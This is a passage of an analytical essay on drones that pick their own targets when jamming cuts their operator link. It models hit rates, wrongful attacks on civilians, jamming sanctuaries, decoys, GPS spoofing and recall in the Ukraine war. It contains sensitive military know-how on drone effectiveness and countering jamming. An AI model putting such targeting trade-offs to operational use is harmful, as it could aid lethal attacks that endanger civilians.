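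The army could make up the missing hits by launching more drones that home on marked targets. It would need about 9 more in case A and 51 more in case B. At the estimated price of a Hornet, less than €5,000, 51 drones would cost less than €255,000. But this works only if links fail at random. If one jammer cuts off a whole raid before anyone marks a target, these drones will hit nothing, however many the army sends, while drones that select their own targets will still score 40 hits per 100 launched.

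Better links can also add more hits than target selection by software. If the army in case B protected its radios well enough to match case A, it would gain 24.5 hits without letting software choose targets.

### Adding attacks on the wrong target

The model so far treats every attack that doesn't hit a proper target as harmless. Assume instead that 2 per cent of piloted and homing attacks, and 10 per cent of attacks in which software chooses the target, hit something they should not, such as a civilian car.

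| Expected wrong attacks | Link only | Homing added | Target selection added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Case B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 6.0 |

Target selection adds 1.5 wrong attacks in case A and 5 in case B. In both cases the army gains four hits for each extra wrong attack. A commander who finds that ratio unacceptable should reject it even in case B, where the ban gives up the most hits. In case B, the army could get the same 59 hits by launching 51 more homing drones, with about 1.5 wrong attacks instead of 6.

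The trade-off between extra hits and wrong attacks depends more on the place than on the jamming. On the mixed road described earlier, where half of the software's attacks would be on civilians, 20 extra hits would come with 20 wrong attacks. On a road that only the army uses, the rate of wrong attacks might be 1 per cent, and 20 extra hits would come with an average of 0.5 wrong attacks.

### Which missions resemble which case

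For fixed targets, a person can choose the bridge or airfield before launch. All 60 drones that lose their link then count as having a marked target, and the army can expect 74 hits without any drone choosing its own target. The defender gains more by attacking the drones' navigation than their link. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front*, explains that Ukraine has to jam satellite navigation, not an operator's link, to counter Russia's new long-range drones and cruise weapons. Russia was preparing to fit its drones with 20-element anti-jam antennas that September. By the usual rule for such antennas, 20 elements can cancel up to 19 jammers.

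Attacks on front-line vehicles mostly resemble case A, because portable jammers usually cut the link after the pilot has seen the vehicle. Controlling the weapon through a cable further reduces the need for it to select its own target. According to a caption in Valle's article, full autonomy may be technically possible in Ukraine but is hardly desirable militarily. However, a cheap, unprotected radio can fail several kilometres from a strong jammer, before the pilot has seen the target, and then even a front-line attack resembles case B.

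The hunt for mobile missile launchers deep in enemy territory is the best example of case B, and each hit may be worth far more than a hit on a truck. If a launcher would have fired several missiles at a city, losing a third of the hits matters a great deal. But the 40 per cent hit rate may be too high for this task. During the 1991 Gulf War, pilots from the American-led coalition hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and a survey for the US Air Force later found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any. If software hit only 10 per cent of the time, target selection would add 5 hits in case B instead of 20.

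Air defence against a mass attack fits neither case well. The crew of a gun sits beside it or a short cable away, so an enemy can seldom cut the link. *Swords and Shields*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, notes that armed forces have typically used autonomous weapons for tactical defence. They let a gun fire by itself because of the speed of the attack. Interceptor drones do depend on a radio link, but once the pilot has marked an incoming drone, the interceptor can home in on it without the link.

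### Would a ban create safe areas?

If drones stop attacking when they lose contact, the enemy can jam the area around whatever it wants to protect. Burak Oktenli calls such an area a "sanctuary" in his Modern War Institute article.

In the model, an enemy that jams the link before the operator has marked a target avoids 0.8 hits per drone if drones may not choose their own targets, but only 0.4 if they may. Allowing drones to choose therefore halves the enemy's gain from early jamming, which is a real advantage. Jamming after the target is marked avoids 0.1 hits per drone under either rule.

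The safe area would give no protection from a weapon sent to stored coordinates, and little from one that had already locked on to its target. To protect a moving target, the enemy would have to jam drones before their operators could see the target, which takes more power or more jammers placed further out.

Even without a ban, enemies also have strong reasons to jam. In NV's report on the December attack on Kyiv, Beskrestnov points out that Ukraine produces all its own electronic warfare systems but imports the missiles that are effective against Shaheds. A country short of missiles will jam drones whatever rules the attacker follows. The deaths in that attack show that jamming does not always make an area safe.

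Jamming does provide some protection. Russian drones have flown around a Ukrainian jammer, and Laichter and Moroziuk explain that such detours reduce a drone's effective range. An attacker under a ban would have to accept this loss of range or find ways to reduce it.

#### Useful behaviour without a link

Oktenli replies that a weapon barred from attacking can still be useful in other ways. A poor fallback can be worse than none, as Ukrainian crews have found by keeping Russian drones turning back and forth.

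Returning home can produce more hits than attacking alone. If drones may select targets, each launch in case B averages 0.59 hits. A drone that has lost its link before marking can either attack by itself, with a 40 per cent chance of success, or fly back for another attempt. Flying back is better if more than 68 per cent of the drones that try it get home (0.40 ÷ 0.59). In case A, the threshold is 58 per cent. This calculation applies to large, reusable drones, but not to small ones that cannot land with a live warhead or to crews whose target will be gone in ten minutes.

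Skyfall's Vampire, a Ukrainian bomber drone, shows that a drone can have more than one fallback. Its antenna has several receivers, which makes it harder to jam. If jamming still cuts its link, it can compare the ground with stored images and follow a route loaded before take-off, according to Euromaidan Press. Skyfall calls the drone completely resistant to Russian electronic warfare, which the outlet considers an exaggeration.

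#### Attacking the jammers

The attacker can also try to destroy the jammers. Swope reports that Ukraine seems to use munitions that aim for the source of jamming signals. On the night of 26–27 July 2026, a Ukrainian drone hit a Murmansk-BN, a very large Russian station for intercepting and jamming communications, in Crimea. Euromaidan Press' *Russia parked a 5,000-kilometer jamming station in Crimea* (2026) reports that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, the strike destroyed it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* credits strikes on electronic warfare and radar sites with weakening Russia's ability to stop attacks.

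Drones can make jammers less effective without destroying them, by forcing them back from the front. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukraine has had to pull back its large vehicle-mounted jammers as enemy drones gained range and stronger links. In free space, a jammer's signal is 25 times weaker at 10 kilometres than at 2 kilometres.

This reply has two limits. Russia has apparently increased its number of Starlink jammers despite Ukraine's attacks on them. And a munition that searches an area for any jammer chooses its own target, so the ban would cover it too. An army can avoid the second problem by having a person locate a particular jammer and send the weapon to it. A treaty could also make an exception for weapons that attack only military transmitters, since software can identify these more reliably than it can identify trucks.

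### Do autonomous weapons encourage jamming?

Swope argues that if Russia and China have autonomous weapons, they will probably be more willing to jam as much of the radio spectrum as possible, because they will no longer need it for tactical fighting.

The need to communicate restrains jamming. At the start of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russian forces jammed their own communications so badly that they began to scale back their electronic attacks after two days, according to a RUSI report cited by Business Insider. Ukrainian soldiers try to coordinate their drone flights for the same reason. Sandboxx's *Ukraine's electronic warfare fight against Russian drones is so chaotic* cites an estimate of more than 60 drones over a single mile of front. An army whose weapons did not need a radio link would have less to lose from jamming that also affected its own side.

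Even an army whose drones needed no link would still need radio for its troops to talk to each other, receive reconnaissance video and call for medical help. Ukrainian experts cited by Kryzhanivska estimate that 70 to 80 per cent of drones are radio-controlled and vulnerable to jamming. Both armies would have to replace a large share of their drones before their fleets stopped depending on radio.

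Cables, like autonomy, make weapons less dependent on radio. Vivdych's figure of 70 per cent for the National Guard suggests that some Ukrainian units already depend much less on radio because of them. If Swope's reasoning is right, cable-guided drones should also make their owners more willing to jam, even though a person steers them.

In *More GNSS Jamming = More AI controlled weapons faster* (2026), the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation argues that better jamming speeds up the development of weapons with the human completely out of the loop. But the abilities it describes are terrain-based navigation and visual lock-on in the final phase, and a drone can have both while a person chooses its target.

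Together, the two claims describe a spiral in which jamming leads armies to buy autonomous weapons and the weapons then lead them to jam more. The first step has better evidence than the second, because the restraint on jamming in Ukraine came from armies that still needed their radios. Swope uses the danger as a reason for the United States to build such weapons. But American weapons would weaken America's own reasons for restraint in the same way. The spiral is therefore also a reason for rivals to accept limits together, since a side that accepted them alone would still face the other's jamming.

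### Decoys, false positions and no recall

A drone that needs no link is safe from some attacks. Laichter and Moroziuk describe how Ukrainian specialists imitated a Russian operator and sent a drone the command to reconnect. The drone dropped its real connection, failed to make a new one and fell to the ground. This attack cannot work on a drone without a command receiver, but the enemy can still deceive its camera.

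Russia is already putting out decoys for cameras to find. According to Brüggmann's *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (2026), China supplies it with growing numbers of inflatable models of military equipment to attract Ukrainian drones. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* describes dummy weapons left in plain view near much better hidden real ones. Along roads in occupied territory, Russian troops have posed mannequins in military gear as air-defence teams. Analysts quoted in Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) think these are probably meant for drones that find and attack targets by themselves. The analysts are guessing at Russia's intention, and nobody has reported how many drones the mannequins have attracted.

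People fall for decoys too. In January 2025 Édouard Maurin, serving in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, faked a radio call for help from a trench. Two minutes later a drone filmed two soldiers coming out of a bunker to check. Maurin's *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026) proposes using such tricks against the software that sorts and classifies targets. He stresses that he has not observed the effect on software, and he has an interest in the idea because his company makes decoys. He also concedes that a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise familiar fakes.

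A pilot who suspects that a target is a mannequin can wait for it to move or ask another crew, but drones running the same software may all attack it until somebody updates them. In case B, if every real target has one decoy beside it that people can recognise but software cannot, the hit rate for attacks on targets the drones choose themselves falls from 40 to 20 per cent, and total hits fall from 59 to 49.

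Camouflage can lead to a worse error than wasting a drone. If an army disguises its trucks as delivery vans, software that ignores vans will miss them. If programmers then add vans to the list of targets, the drones become more dangerous to everyone who drives a van.

The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, observes that electronic warfare and GPS spoofing have made autonomous platforms less effective in Ukraine since late summer 2024, and expects this to make fully autonomous weapons more urgent. But a drone that chooses its own targets without a link to an operator can still miscalculate its position. If a commander authorises attacks in a corridor 2 kilometres wide and spoofing shifts the drone's calculated position by 3 kilometres, the drone may search entirely outside the corridor while its computer shows that it is inside. Matching the camera's view to a stored map could reveal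 the error, unless snow, smoke or fresh destruction has changed the view.

A commander may also need to stop an attack because something has changed, such as a ceasefire or the arrival of friendly troops. A drone that can search for two hours could still be looking for targets long after the attack stopped being politically acceptable. The commander could still recall it, because a short abort message can get through jamming that would block video, but not if the designer left out the receiver to save money.

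### Speed, numbers and pilots

Armies would still have reasons to want autonomous weapons if jamming disappeared, and the most important is speed. *Ukraine's war leadership sets new electronic warfare tasks* (Mukhina, 2026) reported in early October that Russia's jet-powered drones were getting past nearly half of Ukraine's air defences, a worse result than the Institute for the Study of War gave for the middle of the month. A drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 72 seconds. An operator who needs ten seconds for each target can approve seven in that time. Against 20 drones arriving together, the defender needs three operators or a gun that fires without approval.

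Swope's example of such a weapon is Bullfrog, an American gun for shooting down drones. He uses it to argue for weapons with two modes, so that a crew can keep a human in the loop and switch to full autonomy only when necessary. Because the crew can be close to the gun, the argument for the autonomous mode depends on reaction time and holds even without jamming.

Speed can also matter for tasks other than choosing targets. Robert Work, a former senior Pentagon official quoted by CNAS (2018), said that humans would be unable to keep up with electronic warfare systems that constantly scan and jam. That is a good reason to let a radio change frequency by itself, but it is no reason to let a drone choose a truck to attack.

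The argument that drones must choose targets because people cannot direct hundreds at once applies only to some attacks. An army can launch many drones without having them choose targets. In Rozouvan's *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*, Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's electronic warfare chief, says that Russia could launch many drones together but had not yet achieved swarming. Russia had already sent thousands of Shaheds to fixed coordinates. An army needs drones that choose targets when they must divide up a moving group of targets faster than people can assign them.

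Homing can also reduce a shortage of pilots. If a drone flies for 20 minutes and needs a person only for the 20 seconds it takes to judge and mark a target, one operator could in theory handle 60 drones. The real number would be much lower, because several drones would find targets at the same moment. Poor links make it harder to relieve the shortage this way, because the operator has to be connected when the drone finds a target.

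Swope also argues that machines do not act out of revenge and might make more predictable decisions than people. Testing that claim requires comparing the mistakes that software and human operators make in similar conditions, including when the link works.
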